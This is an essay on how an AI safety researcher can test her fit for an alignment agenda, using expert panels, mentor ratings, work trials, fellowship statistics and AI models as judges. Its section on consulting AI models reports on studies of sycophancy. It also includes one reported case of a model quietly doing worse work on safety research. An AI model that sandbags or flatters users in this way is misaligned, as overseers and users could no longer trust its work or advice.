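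The surveys and counts from 2026 don't provide an outside ranking either. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) asked readers and a panel of 14 researchers how likely various disputed claims were to be true, but didn't ask them to rank agendas. In December, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* sorted the projects at four fellowships by theme, which shows what mentors want to supervise, usually their own specialty. More than 270 experts contributed to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, but they judged risks rather than agendas, so someone would still have to work out how much each agenda reduces each risk.

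### Judges who copy one another or a funder

Twelve judges provide much less than twelve opinions' worth of evidence if they all read the same blogs. If the errors in any two judges' ratings have a correlation of r, then n judges are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With twelve judges and a correlation of 0.5, that is 12/6.5, or fewer than two. Adding another hundred similar judges wouldn't raise it above two, so the organiser would do better to look for a few people from different circles.

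Discussion can make the problem worse. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities assessed 97 projects and could revise their scores after seeing other people's. Evaluators were more likely to lower a score after seeing lower ones than to raise it after seeing higher ones. One harsh judge could therefore lead a group to rank an agenda low, even if several members would have rated it highly on their own.

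But judges can also learn from one another. Makany and Zinovyeva found that members of the Italian committees who happened to serve with more accomplished colleagues wrote longer reports and adopted similar standards. The organiser should therefore collect ratings before and after any discussion, and ask everyone who changes a rating which argument persuaded them.

A funder can influence judges who have never met. AE Studio also surveyed about 250 effective altruists who didn't work on technical alignment. Respondents predicted that their community would rate AI and other existential risks at 4.43 out of 5, but the actual average was 3.84. Their predictions were closer to the distribution of funding than to people's actual views. Someone who defers, out of modesty, to what they believe the community thinks may therefore be adopting the priorities of its largest funder.

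That funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has supported Redwood Research and paid for Arb Research's review, so alignment may have few judges with no connection to it. A funder that relied on surveys of insiders could also confirm its own choices. If it hired a hundred people to work on evaluations because a survey had ranked that work first, those people would answer the next survey. Nadia's organiser can check for this by comparing the average rating from judges supported by the agenda's main funder with the average from other judges.

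## Mentor feedback, work trials and funding decisions

The panel rated how much good a researcher of average ability would do on each agenda, so its ratings can't show where Nadia in particular should work. Suppose she is x times as productive as an average interpretability researcher and would be y times as productive as an average evaluations researcher. If the panel's ratings of 5 for interpretability and 7 for evaluations are right, she should stay in interpretability only if 5x is more than 7y. That requires x/y to be more than 1.4, and she believes it is 2.

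That is a fit claim, which is easier to check than an importance claim because other people can watch Nadia try the work. None of the evidence below can show that interpretability matters.

| Evidence | Who judges | What they see | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The researcher | Their own memories of past work | Vague standards, flattering memories |
| Mentor's report | Someone who has supervised them | Months of real work | Kindness, a stake in the agenda, few people to compare |
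| Work trial | A team that might hire them | Days or weeks on a set task | The choice of task, inexperience, lack of effort |
| Admission or grant | Reviewers | An application, sometimes a test | Chance, the budget, the funder's priorities |

### How well do people know their own abilities?

People who think they are good at something are only a little more likely than others to be good at it. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses comparing people's ratings of their own abilities with test scores, grades or supervisors' judgements. The average correlation was 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If ratings and performance both follow bell curves, someone who rates themselves above average has about a 59 per cent chance of being above average.

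People judge some of their abilities much more accurately than others. The correlation was 0.63 for language skills but only 0.09 for nonverbal skills, such as telling from someone's eyes whether they are lying. Language learners soon find out whether they used the right word, but people rarely find out whether they spotted a liar. Self-ratings were also more accurate for specific abilities than for general ones (0.28 against 0.18), and for simple tasks than for complex ones (0.32 against 0.20). Familiarity with the task helped slightly (0.32 against 0.26). Each comparison uses only a few meta-analyses, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

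Alignment research is complex, and people disagree about what counts as doing it well, so Nadia should expect her self-rating to be less accurate than a language learner's. "Could I reproduce the main result of this paper in a week?" is a better question for her than "Am I good at interpretability?" She also has to guess how good she would be at evaluations, which she has never tried, and a mistake in either estimate makes the ratio wrong.

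These correlations can't show whether people rate themselves too high or too low. Machine-learning researchers seem to be too optimistic, at least about their papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey of people who submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. The median author gave their paper about a 70 per cent chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted only about 26 per cent of papers. Authors who had one paper accepted and another rejected thought the rejected one was better about a third of the time. Careless reviewing could explain those disagreements, but not why authors expected nearly three times as many acceptances as there were.

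In *Research Principles for 6 Months of AI Alignment Studies*, Tekofsky (2022) wrote that she had a grant to study alignment but didn't know whether she was the right person for it. She thought most people can't know this about themselves, and called self-assessment a trap because of motivated reasoning and other biases. Instead of assessing herself, she promised to publish her work as she went, including her confusions and dead ends, so that other people could evaluate it.

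Tekofsky also worried that publishing can distort a researcher's work, because readers reward some kinds of work more than others and the researcher may gradually start producing whatever they praise. A project's results can also mislead. Tekofsky guessed that she had only about a 20 per cent chance of ending up on a useful path if she explored new approaches. If most well-suited people would fail at such a project, failure is weak evidence of poor fit, and readers will learn more from how she chose and tested her ideas.

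### Asking a mentor for a comparison

Nadia may remember that an experiment took her three weeks, but her mentor may also know that other people needed one week for something similar, or that nobody else got it to work. Mentors also notice things that researchers easily forget about their own work, such as how much help they needed and which mistakes they repeat.

But mentors like to be kind. Zell and Krizan point out that people give praise generously and that recipients usually take it as a sign of ability, so mentors' ratings need interpreting too. MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, asks mentors to rate their fellows, and the average in four recent cohorts was between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 (MATS, 2026). A fellow rated 7 may feel encouraged, although most of the others probably did better.

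Mentors may also form one general impression and let it influence everything else they say. MATS asks them to rate separately a researcher's skill in the field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall factor accounted for 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in these ratings. People who are strong in one of these areas may really be strong in the others, but Nadia shouldn't assume that a mentor who praises both her experiments and her strategic judgement has examined the two separately.

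Few mentors have many people to compare. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, so a typical mentor sees one or two at a time. Mentors also have a stake in what their mentees work on. In its retrospective on the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS listed "advancing my particular projects" among the benefits that mentors most often reported. A mentor who needs help with an interpretability project has a reason to tell a good interpretability researcher that the work suits them.

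Even supervisors without such a stake disagree. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, cite research in which two supervisors' ratings of the same employee had a correlation of 0.60 in simple jobs and 0.48 in complex ones. If r is that correlation, the reliability of the average of n supervisors' ratings is

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

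With r at 0.48, asking a second supervisor raises the reliability to 0.65, and asking a third raises it to 0.73. A second opinion is therefore well worth having, provided the supervisors haven't already agreed on what to say.

Nadia will learn more if she asks how she compares with particular people on both agendas. She could ask her interpretability mentor how many weeks she, Tom and their colleague Priya would each need for a typical project. After trying some evaluations work, she could ask the person who supervised it the same question about an evaluations project. Both supervisors consider Priya a typical researcher. Nadia shouldn't tell either of them which answer she hopes for, because Danziger and colleagues found that advisers tend to favour whatever the person they're advising already prefers.

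| Researcher | Interpretability project | Evaluations project |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 4 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Tom | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Priya | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |

Nadia is twice as fast as Tom at interpretability (8/4) and two-thirds as fast at evaluations (4/6), so she has a comparative advantage in interpretability by a factor of 3. The two projects don't have to be the same size, because each column compares people on the same project. She had assumed a factor of 4, because she thought she was twice as productive on interpretability as on evaluations and that the reverse was true of Tom. The supervisors agree that her comparative advantage is in interpretability but think it is smaller than she assumed.

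If there are enough places for everyone, Nadia should compare herself with Priya instead. Nadia is 1.5 times as fast as a typical researcher at interpretability and no faster at evaluations. With the panel's ratings, she would produce 1.5 × 5 = 7.5 units on interpretability and 1 × 7 = 7 on evaluations, so she should stay in interpretability, though the margin is small.

Suppose the evaluations supervisor had said the researcher would need five weeks instead of six. If that were right, she would produce 1.2 × 7 = 8.4 units on evaluations and should move. But one supervisor's opinion after a short trial is much less reliable than several opinions after four years, so she should assume she would need somewhere between five weeks and the typical six. At five and a half weeks, evaluations would be worth about 7.6 units, which is almost a tie.

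The interpretability mentor may never have seen Tom do interpretability, in which case that entry is a guess. If the mentor is also uncomfortable comparing colleagues by name, Nadia could ask about people who have left, or ask how many of the last five people the mentor supervised would have finished sooner than she did.

### How well do work trials predict performance?

In a work trial, candidates do a sample of the job and someone else assesses it. Psychologists have mostly studied a form called the work-sample test, in which an employer gives every candidate the same tasks. They measure its validity as the correlation between test scores and job performance.

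An influential 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter put the validity of work samples at 0.54, higher than that of interviews or tests of general mental ability, according to Master HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates*. Sackett and colleagues lowered the figure to 0.33. Someone who does better than average on a work sample has about a 68 per cent chance of doing better than average in the job by the older estimate, and about a 61 per cent chance by the newer one.

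Part of the reason for the change is that Schmidt and Hunter had relied on a 1974 review, while Sackett and colleagues used a 2005 meta-analysis of 54 studies. Sackett and colleagues also argued that researchers had been inflating the validity of many selection methods with a statistical correction. If an employer hires only people with high scores on a test, their scores will be close together, so the test will seem to predict little about which of them does best, even if it would have worked well on all applicants. Researchers therefore correct the correlation upward to estimate what it would have been among all applicants.

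The correction makes sense if the employer chose people by their scores on that test, or on something very similar. But in 53 of the 54 work-sample studies, researchers tested people who already had the job. Employers had probably chosen most of those people in some other way, so their scores were nearly as spread out as applicants' scores would have been. Sackett and colleagues therefore left this correction out and adjusted only for errors in measuring job performance, which raised the average correlation from 0.26 to 0.33.

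Structured interviews, in which the interviewer asks everyone the same planned questions, had the highest validity, at 0.42. However, their validity varies more between settings than that of work samples. Based on the standard deviations in Master HR's table (0.19 for structured interviews and 0.09 for work samples), about one setting in ten would have a validity below 0.18 for interviews and below 0.21 for work samples. In a follow-up paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, the same team urges employers to consider this variation as well as the average.

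These figures apply only roughly to alignment research. They come from a wide range of jobs, and a test that takes an afternoon can't include the parts of research that take months, such as deciding when to abandon an idea. A trial lasting several weeks may be a better predictor, but it costs far more to run.

### A trial in the other agenda

Nadia has already learned more about her ability in interpretability from four years of work than she could from any trial. A trial would be most useful for finding out how good she would be at evaluations. She could ask Tom's team for six weeks of paid work.

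The team should choose the question. If Nadia has to find her own, she may spend most of the six weeks deciding what to work on, which is a different skill from building a good test. She should also use whatever AI tools the team normally uses, because otherwise the trial would measure how well she works without them, which the job no longer requires. Since she is a beginner, the supervisor should rate her first two weeks and her last two separately. If she was slow at first and nearly as fast as the rest of the team by the end, the last two weeks are the better guide to how she would do over the next three years.

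Somebody outside the team could compare Nadia with its members by grading her work alongside work by two of them on similar tasks, without knowing who did which. Her style may still give her away, but this would make it harder for Tom to be lenient.

A researcher who wants to keep their current agenda can easily fail a work trial on purpose, or just not try very hard. Nadia might keep answering messages about her interpretability project, do mediocre work on evaluations, and conclude with relief that she was right about her strengths. She can make this less tempting by handing over her other projects for the six weeks and writing down beforehand which result would persuade her to move. Researchers can also bias a trial by arranging it in the agenda they already prefer, with a supervisor who already likes them. A good result would then show that they are competent, but not that they would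 be worse at anything else.

### How an alignment fellowship chooses people

Fellowships give newcomers a longer trial. The autumn 2026 programme at MATS lasted ten weeks and ended on 4 December. Fellows worked with a mentor and received housing, meals, $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing. Fellows can apply for an extension, which normally provides six more months of funding. MATS decides using the mentor's evaluation and its own review of the proposed research, and has recently accepted about 80 per cent of applicants.

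Getting in is much harder. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the figures for summer 2026:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the final stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| At least one group of mentors invited them to a test or interview, or ranked them | 519 | 23.6% |
| At least one group of mentors ranked them | 189 | 8.6% |
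| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model first screened the applications, then scored the remaining ones for research, technical and other skills. At the final stage, applicants chose which groups of mentors to apply to, and each group ranked the people it wanted. MATS waitlisted the 63 people whom mentors ranked but who didn't get an offer.

MATS has checked several of its measures against later judgements. Before summer 2026, it gave applicants a standard coding test from CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that people who got in had usually scored higher than people who didn't, but that fellows with higher scores didn't tend to get better ratings from mentors. In summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran one group of mentors and set their own five-hour take-home test. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*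 found almost no relationship between applicants' results on that test and MATS's scores for their applications. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that reviewers' scores for the research plans fellows write during the programme were only weakly related to mentors' ratings or later publications.

| Measure | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Coding test (three cohorts) | Mentors' ratings | −0.11, −0.18, 0.02 |
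| Application score (summer 2026) | Five-hour take-home test | 0.05 |
| Research plan (three cohorts) | Mentors' ratings | 0.23, 0.11, 0.06 |
| Research plan (three cohorts) | Number of later publications | 0.03, −0.04, 0.04 |

MATS takes the first row as strong evidence against using the coding test to choose fellows. That may be too harsh, because MATS used those scores for selection, so the problem of narrow ranges applies. A weak programmer who got in must have impressed the reviewers in some other way, perhaps with good published research, and may have done well in the programme for that reason. Even a useful coding test could then look useless among those admitted. MATS does mention this problem for the take-home test, which only 87 people from an already selected group had completed.

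A test of research taste, in which applicants evaluated an imaginary research direction, predicted mentors' choices somewhat better. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47 per cent of people in the top tier and 12 per cent in the bottom tier. It can't yet show whether people in the top tier did better research. The graders flagged 24 of the 393 test-takers for misusing AI tools, and those 24 scored almost exactly the same on average as the top tier. Researchers who set themselves a short written test should therefore be wary of a good result if an AI model helped.

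MATS says about 80 per cent of its alumni now work directly on AI safety or security, and about 10 per cent have helped to found an organisation or research team. But these figures don't show that MATS is good at measuring fit, because the programme also helps the people it picks. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 people said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, 30 credited a stronger CV, 24 professional connections, and 21 a reference from their mentor. The 123 people who answered the survey were also probably more successful than those who didn't.

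The same problem affects any attempt to judge a funder by its applicants' later careers. Winners may publish more because they were better researchers, or because the money gave them time to do research. Comparing people who narrowly won a grant with people who narrowly missed one can show what effect the money had, but not how well the funder recognises talent, because the funder rated the two groups about equally.

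### Would another committee have decided differently?

The organisers of NeurIPS have twice tested how much a paper's acceptance depends on luck. In 2021, they sent each of 882 papers to two committees without telling the reviewers. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of them, or 23 per cent. If both committees had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed about 35 per cent.

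Each committee accepted about 23 per cent of the papers. Learning that one committee had rejected a paper lowers the chance that the other accepted it to 14.9 per cent, while learning that one had accepted it raises the chance to 49 per cent. An acceptance at a selective conference is therefore much stronger evidence than a rejection.

Committees disagreed even more about which papers were best. If the conference had accepted only the papers recommended for a talk or other special attention, about 3 per cent of the total, the other committee would have rejected 89 per cent of one committee's choices. A fellowship that accepts 6 per cent of applicants may have a similar problem, although it can also use tests and interviews.

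Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, looked again at an earlier version of the experiment, which they had run in 2014. They split each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + reviewer's general generosity + reviewer's personal opinion of the paper

The variances of the three parts, which measure how much each contributes to differences between scores, were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. So after correcting for reviewers' generosity, about half of the remaining variation was personal opinion that other reviewers didn't share.

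Cortes and Lawrence also counted citations seven years later. Higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, but not among 414 accepted papers. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. A paper can attract citations for reasons other than quality, but MATS reached a similar conclusion about applicants. Its *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that what reviewers knew from the application explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts. It suggests that selection can at best identify applicants who are unlikely to succeed, and that ranking the top fifth is largely guesswork.

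Grant reviewers probably disagree at least as much, since they usually have to judge a plan instead of a finished paper.

### Rejections that have little to do with the applicant

Even if reviewers agreed perfectly about everyone's ability, they would still have to reject good people when the money ran out. The 63 people on the MATS waiting list were a third of the applicants its mentors had ranked. Some of them would have become fellows if the budget had been larger or fewer people had applied that summer.

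A funder also has its own view of which agendas matter. It might turn down an excellent evaluations researcher because it already supports three similar projects, expects companies to do that work anyway, or would rather fund governance research. Its reviewers may also favour their own fields, as some of Li's did. If a funder rejects Nadia's application to work on evaluations, she may learn more about its views on evaluations than about her own ability. Likewise, a grant from a programme that funds only interpretability shows that she beat other interpretability researchers, but not that interpretability is important.

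Different mentors also want different people. According to MATS's 2026 analysis, interpretability mentors gave much weight to mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight mentors gave more to software engineering and soft skills. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compared 25 groups' rankings with the central score for each applicant. The correlations ranged from −0.60 to 0.88, so some groups largely agreed with the central score and others preferred people with lower scores. Most groups had ranked only a handful of people, so some of that range must be chance, but a rejection by one group is still poor evidence of what another would have decided.

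### Combining a self-rating, a trial and a rejection

Suppose Nadia wants to know whether she would be better at evaluations than the average applicant to a fellowship like MATS. She starts by assuming a 50 per cent chance that she would be. She then rates herself above average and does better than average in a work trial, but the fellowship rejects her.

The likelihood ratios for the first two follow from the correlations. With a correlation of 0.29, 59.4 per cent of people who are above average rate themselves above average, compared with 40.6 per cent of the rest, which gives a ratio of 1.46. With a validity of 0.33, the corresponding figures for the trial are 60.7 and 39.3 per cent, which gives a ratio of 1.54.

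If the fellowship never made a mistake, it would give all 126 places to people from the better half of its 2,203 applicants. It would still reject about 89 per cent of that half and everyone in the other half, so the ratio for the rejection would be 0.89. A real fellowship makes mistakes, which would bring the ratio closer to 1, so this is the most that the rejection should count against her.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance that she is above average |
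|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 50% |
| Rates herself above average | 1.46 | 59% |
| Does better than average in a trial | 1.54 | 69% |
| Fellowship rejects her | 0.89 | 67% |

The rejection will probably upset her more than the trial pleased her, but it should move her estimate by only 2 or 3 percentage points, compared with 10 for the trial. If she had done better than about 98 per cent of people in the trial, it would deserve more weight, and would alone raise her estimate from the original 50 per cent to about 76 per cent.

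She would be counting some of the evidence twice if she rated herself after hearing how the trial went, or if the fellowship saw the trial's result before rejecting her.

The same rejection is more informative about whether she is exceptional. Suppose she thinks she has a 10 per cent chance of being in the top tenth of applicants. A fellowship that never made mistakes would accept more than half of that tenth, so a rejection would lower her estimate to about 5 per cent. Someone whose plan depends on being among the best in the field should therefore take a rejection more seriously than someone who only needs to be good.

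Rejections are also stronger evidence when most people succeed and the judges have seen a lot of the applicant's work. The MATS extension turns down about 20 per cent of the fellows who apply. Suppose it rejects 10 per cent of those who are above average and 30 per cent of the others. If Nadia had come to put her chance of being above average at 69 per cent and then failed to get an extension, she should lower it to about 43 per cent.

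### Reading too much into one rejection

People who give up after their first rejection from a selective programme are acting as if it accepts nearly everyone suitable. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about a quarter of the applicants in summer 2026 had applied to MATS before. Mentors ranked 15.2 per cent of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2 per cent of first-time applicants.

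The figures show that many people whom MATS once turned down were good enough for its mentors to want later. Applying again doesn't necessarily more than double anyone's chances, though. The people who came back may have been the ones who nearly got in or who had done the most research since, and they may also have learned how to write the application.

Several rejections are stronger evidence than one. If five fellowships like the one in the example each rejected Nadia, and their decisions were independent, her chance of being above average would fall from 50 per cent to 35. But they would all have read much the same CV, so her chance should fall by less than that. She would learn more by asking one of the fellowships whether she had failed a test, lost out to people with more experience, or wanted to work on something it wasn't funding.

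Researchers can also welcome a rejection for self-serving reasons. Suppose Nadia half-heartedly applies to one evaluations fellowship, is rejected along with 94 per cent of applicants, and tells her friends that she has tested her fit for evaluations. The rejection is almost no evidence about her ability, but she would be using it to justify keeping the job she already wanted to keep. To guard against this, she can ask what she would have concluded if an interpretability fellowship had rejected her. If she would have blamed the competition and applied again, she should reapply to the evaluations fellowship too.

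## Asking an AI model to judge a research direction

Few researchers can assemble twelve outside judges or persuade a rival team to take them on for six weeks, but anyone can consult an AI model. Unlike Nadia's colleagues, a model has no job or reputation that depends on interpretability. But it may be a poor judge of which agendas matter, and it may give her the answer she seems to want.

She could ask a model to do part of the panel's job and rank the anonymous cases for interpretability and evaluations. She could also have it play a committed evaluations researcher and argue with her, which would be good practice for an ideological Turing test. Or she could describe an experiment, such as her joint test with Tom, and ask it to predict the result. She expects her tools to catch 16 of the 20 saboteurs in that test. If a model predicts 7, she should find out why before spending three weeks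 on it.

Most of the evidence on how well models do this kind of work is about experiments. There is hardly any about ranking agendas.

### Choosing and predicting experiments

The best models can already choose experiments at least as well as human experts when someone else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended machine-learning tasks. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and *TasteVal* compared the models with the best human attempt at each task. To reach the same score, those attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. With only eight tasks, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37.

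These tasks all had a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, an earlier model, Opus 5, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times. The experts had been able to see their scores, and a drop that size on four tasks could be due to chance. But nobody can score an agenda's importance, and Jaffe and Sherburn point out that TasteVal doesn't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving.

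They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The crudest method is to guess that each score will match the previous one. The newest models' error was about halfway between that method's error and the lowest error possible given the random variation between runs.

Predictions improve when the model can see earlier results. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) used 2,653 records of real experiments to test how well models could rank untried changes to an AI system. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings averaged 0.51 across five research settings when the models saw no records, and 0.77 when they saw records from the same setting. In a comparison of 13 models in one setting, the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without them. Nadia should therefore give the model her group's past results, including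 the failures, before asking whether her tools will work.

Training a model to compare research ideas can also help. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could tell which of two published research ideas had worked better. General-purpose models of the time did about as well as guessing, but their model, trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, was right 77 per cent of the time. On a harder set of 45 pairs, it scored 64.4 per cent, while the majority vote of five human experts scored 48.9 per cent. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reported that small models trained for a similar task matched or beat the leading general-purpose ones.

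Models are much worse at choosing between two directions when the deciding evidence takes longer to appear. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 502 points at which an AI agent could have gone in either of two directions and later work showed which was better. They asked 14 models to choose, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the better direction again when the options were reversed. The best model scored 59.7 per cent. A model that guessed separately each time would score 25 per cent, and one that picked a direction at random and stuck to it would score 50. Average accuracy was 62 per cent when a decisive fact was already visible, but 21 per cent when it emerged only after substantial further work. Having models reason for longer made almost no difference.

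For these agents, "later" meant later in the same task, whereas evidence about whether interpretability deserves more people than evaluations may take a decade to arrive.

### Judging a proposal or an agenda

Even human experts find it hard to judge research ideas before anyone has tried them. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each spend about 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas and an AI system wrote the other 24. Reviewers rated each idea's effectiveness out of 10 beforehand, and other reviewers rated the finished project without knowing where the idea came from.

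| Source of idea | Expected effectiveness | Effectiveness after the project |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| AI system | 6.00 | 4.13 |

Ratings before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases, partly because reviewers disagree with one another. Newer models may also write better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which produced these ideas. But human reviewers gave the inflated ratings, so Nadia's outside panel could make the same mistake if one agenda's supporters write more attractive plans.

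The closest test to ranking alignment agendas is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark in which ten safety researchers rated model-written proposals for short projects. At first the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues had them discuss the proposals in pairs, then kept only comparisons in which a researcher felt confident and saw a large difference. This left 92 pairs of proposals, on which they estimate that other researchers agreed 77 per cent of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and most of the others did no better than chance.

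Baig and colleagues also asked five models which project's results would matter more for making advanced AI safer. Each model's answers had correlations of 0.56 to 0.83 with its own overall preferences, but only 0.07 to 0.23 with the researchers' preferences. The models may be bad at judging importance, or the researchers may have cared more about other qualities, such as novelty. The benchmark can't show which explanation is right because it measures agreement with ten researchers, who could themselves be wrong about what matters. The researchers were also comparing projects rather than agendas, and a good project can belong to an agenda that already has too many people working on it.

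None of these studies measures whether a model can tell which agenda matters more. Suppose, generously, that a model ranks agendas as accurately as Fable 5 matched the researchers, and is right 60 per cent of the time whichever agenda matters more. A ranking in favour of interpretability then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If Nadia was 50 per cent confident that interpretability matters more, the ranking should raise her confidence to 60 per cent.

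### How often do models side with the user?

AI researchers call it sycophancy when a model flatters users or agrees with them without good reason. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models in 390 conversations designed to provoke sycophancy, with another model playing a user who kept pressing for a particular answer. Grok 4.6 gave in or flattered the user least often, in 26 per cent of conversations, and Gemini 3.8 Flash most often, in 64 per cent. Ordinary conversations probably produce lower rates, and failures were least common in science and technology. But 94 per cent of failures came after the model's first reply, so Nadia should ask for a ranking in a single message and not argue with the model.

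How the user phrases the question also matters. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. When the user said "I've settled on" an option before asking whether it was better, agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, and it rose in 105 of the models. Yet many newer models agreed less when the question ended in "right?" than when it was neutral, and nearly all agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?". Nadia would find it hard to correct for these effects, so it is safer for her to hide which agenda is hers.

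If Nadia reveals her preference, a favourable answer becomes weaker evidence. Suppose the model from the earlier example becomes 24 percentage points more likely to choose interpretability, whether or not it is better. The model would then choose interpretability 84 per cent of the time when that was right and 64 per cent when it was wrong. A favourable ranking would raise Nadia's confidence from 50 per cent to only 57. An unfavourable one would lower it to 31 per cent, compared with 40 if she had hidden her preference, because criticism is more surprising from a model that tends to agree with her.

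A model's response can also depend on who appears to be asking. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly 150,000 simulated conversations with four models. The models accepted arguments from left-leaning users more readily than from right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. How expert the user seemed also affected how readily the models accepted arguments. The result may not carry over to research agendas, because the debates were political and further training could reverse the political bias. Nadia should still leave out her four years of experience and turn off any feature that lets the model use her earlier conversations.

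### Does flattery mislead people?

Sycophantic advice can still improve people's decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices on subjects such as investing and public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for their leaning than against it, yet on average their choices moved away from that leaning. In tasks with a correct answer, they became slightly more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. A more sycophantic version of the chatbot moved people away from their leaning less.

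People also became more confident after using the chatbot, even in tasks with no correct answer. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale after a discussion with an AI assistant. The increase did not differ significantly between flattering and objective assistants. Nadia may feel surer of her agenda after talking to either kind, and shouldn't treat that feeling as evidence.

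Flattery may do more harm when people want to be in the right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model were less willing to repair the relationship than those whose model challenged them. Nadia's attachment to interpretability is probably more like a quarrel she cares about than an investment decision in an experiment.

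### A protocol for ranking agendas

Nadia should have someone else prepare the two cases as they would for the panel, at the same length and without names, and remove any sign of which agenda she works on. She should ask the model a general question, such as which agenda would do more to prevent harm from advanced AI. Asking how to discover what a model is hiding would strongly favor interpretability.

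She then submits the cases in both orders, each time in a new conversation, and treats the result as a tie if the ranking changes. She repeats this with models from several companies. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. A model's judgment in this area may therefore be less trustworthy than its general ability suggests.

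Finally, she asks each model for its ranking before its reasons, and records the ranking before reading the reasons. Otherwise she may start judging them, and she is practised at finding fault with arguments for evaluations.

Some of these steps have better support than others:

| Step | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the user's preference | Parikh's personal decisions | Stating a preference raised agreement by 24 points |
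| Hide the authors | Wen and colleagues added famous laboratories' names to the worse idea | Their trained system resisted the names |
| Use the same form | Wen and colleagues compared longer and shorter ideas | Slight bias towards longer ideas |
| Ask a general question | Baig and colleagues removed the question that had prompted both proposals | Accuracy rose by 17 points on 18 pairs |
| Reverse the order | Baig and colleagues swapped the proposals | Stated probabilities moved by up to 25 points, depending on the model |
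| Combine several models | None for agendas | Unknown |
| Ask for the ranking first | None | Unknown |

Combining models may add little because they learn from much of the same text. Asking for the ranking before the reasons could make the ranking worse, if writing out reasons helps a model to judge. Baig and colleagues asked for the reasons first in their prompts for scoring single proposals, and Fable 5 did better on their benchmark when it reasoned for longer. Nadia should therefore let the models think before they answer, and only ask them to put the ranking at the top of the reply.

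Nobody has tested the whole protocol, and it is easy to cheat. If every answer were a coin toss, Nadia would have a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one favourable ranking in five attempts. She should choose the models, wording and number of attempts beforehand, and keep every result.

### Arguing with a simulated rival

There seems to be no published study of models defending a rival alignment agenda. The model might give in too easily, leading Nadia to conclude that the case for evaluations is weak. In Pulipaka and colleagues' conversations, the models' most common failure was abandoning a well-supported position under pressure, without new evidence. They did this in 33 per cent of conversations on average, but in only 5 per cent when instructed to put accuracy first. Those instructions also made most of the models colder towards the user, but Nadia can probably tolerate that in an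 opponent.

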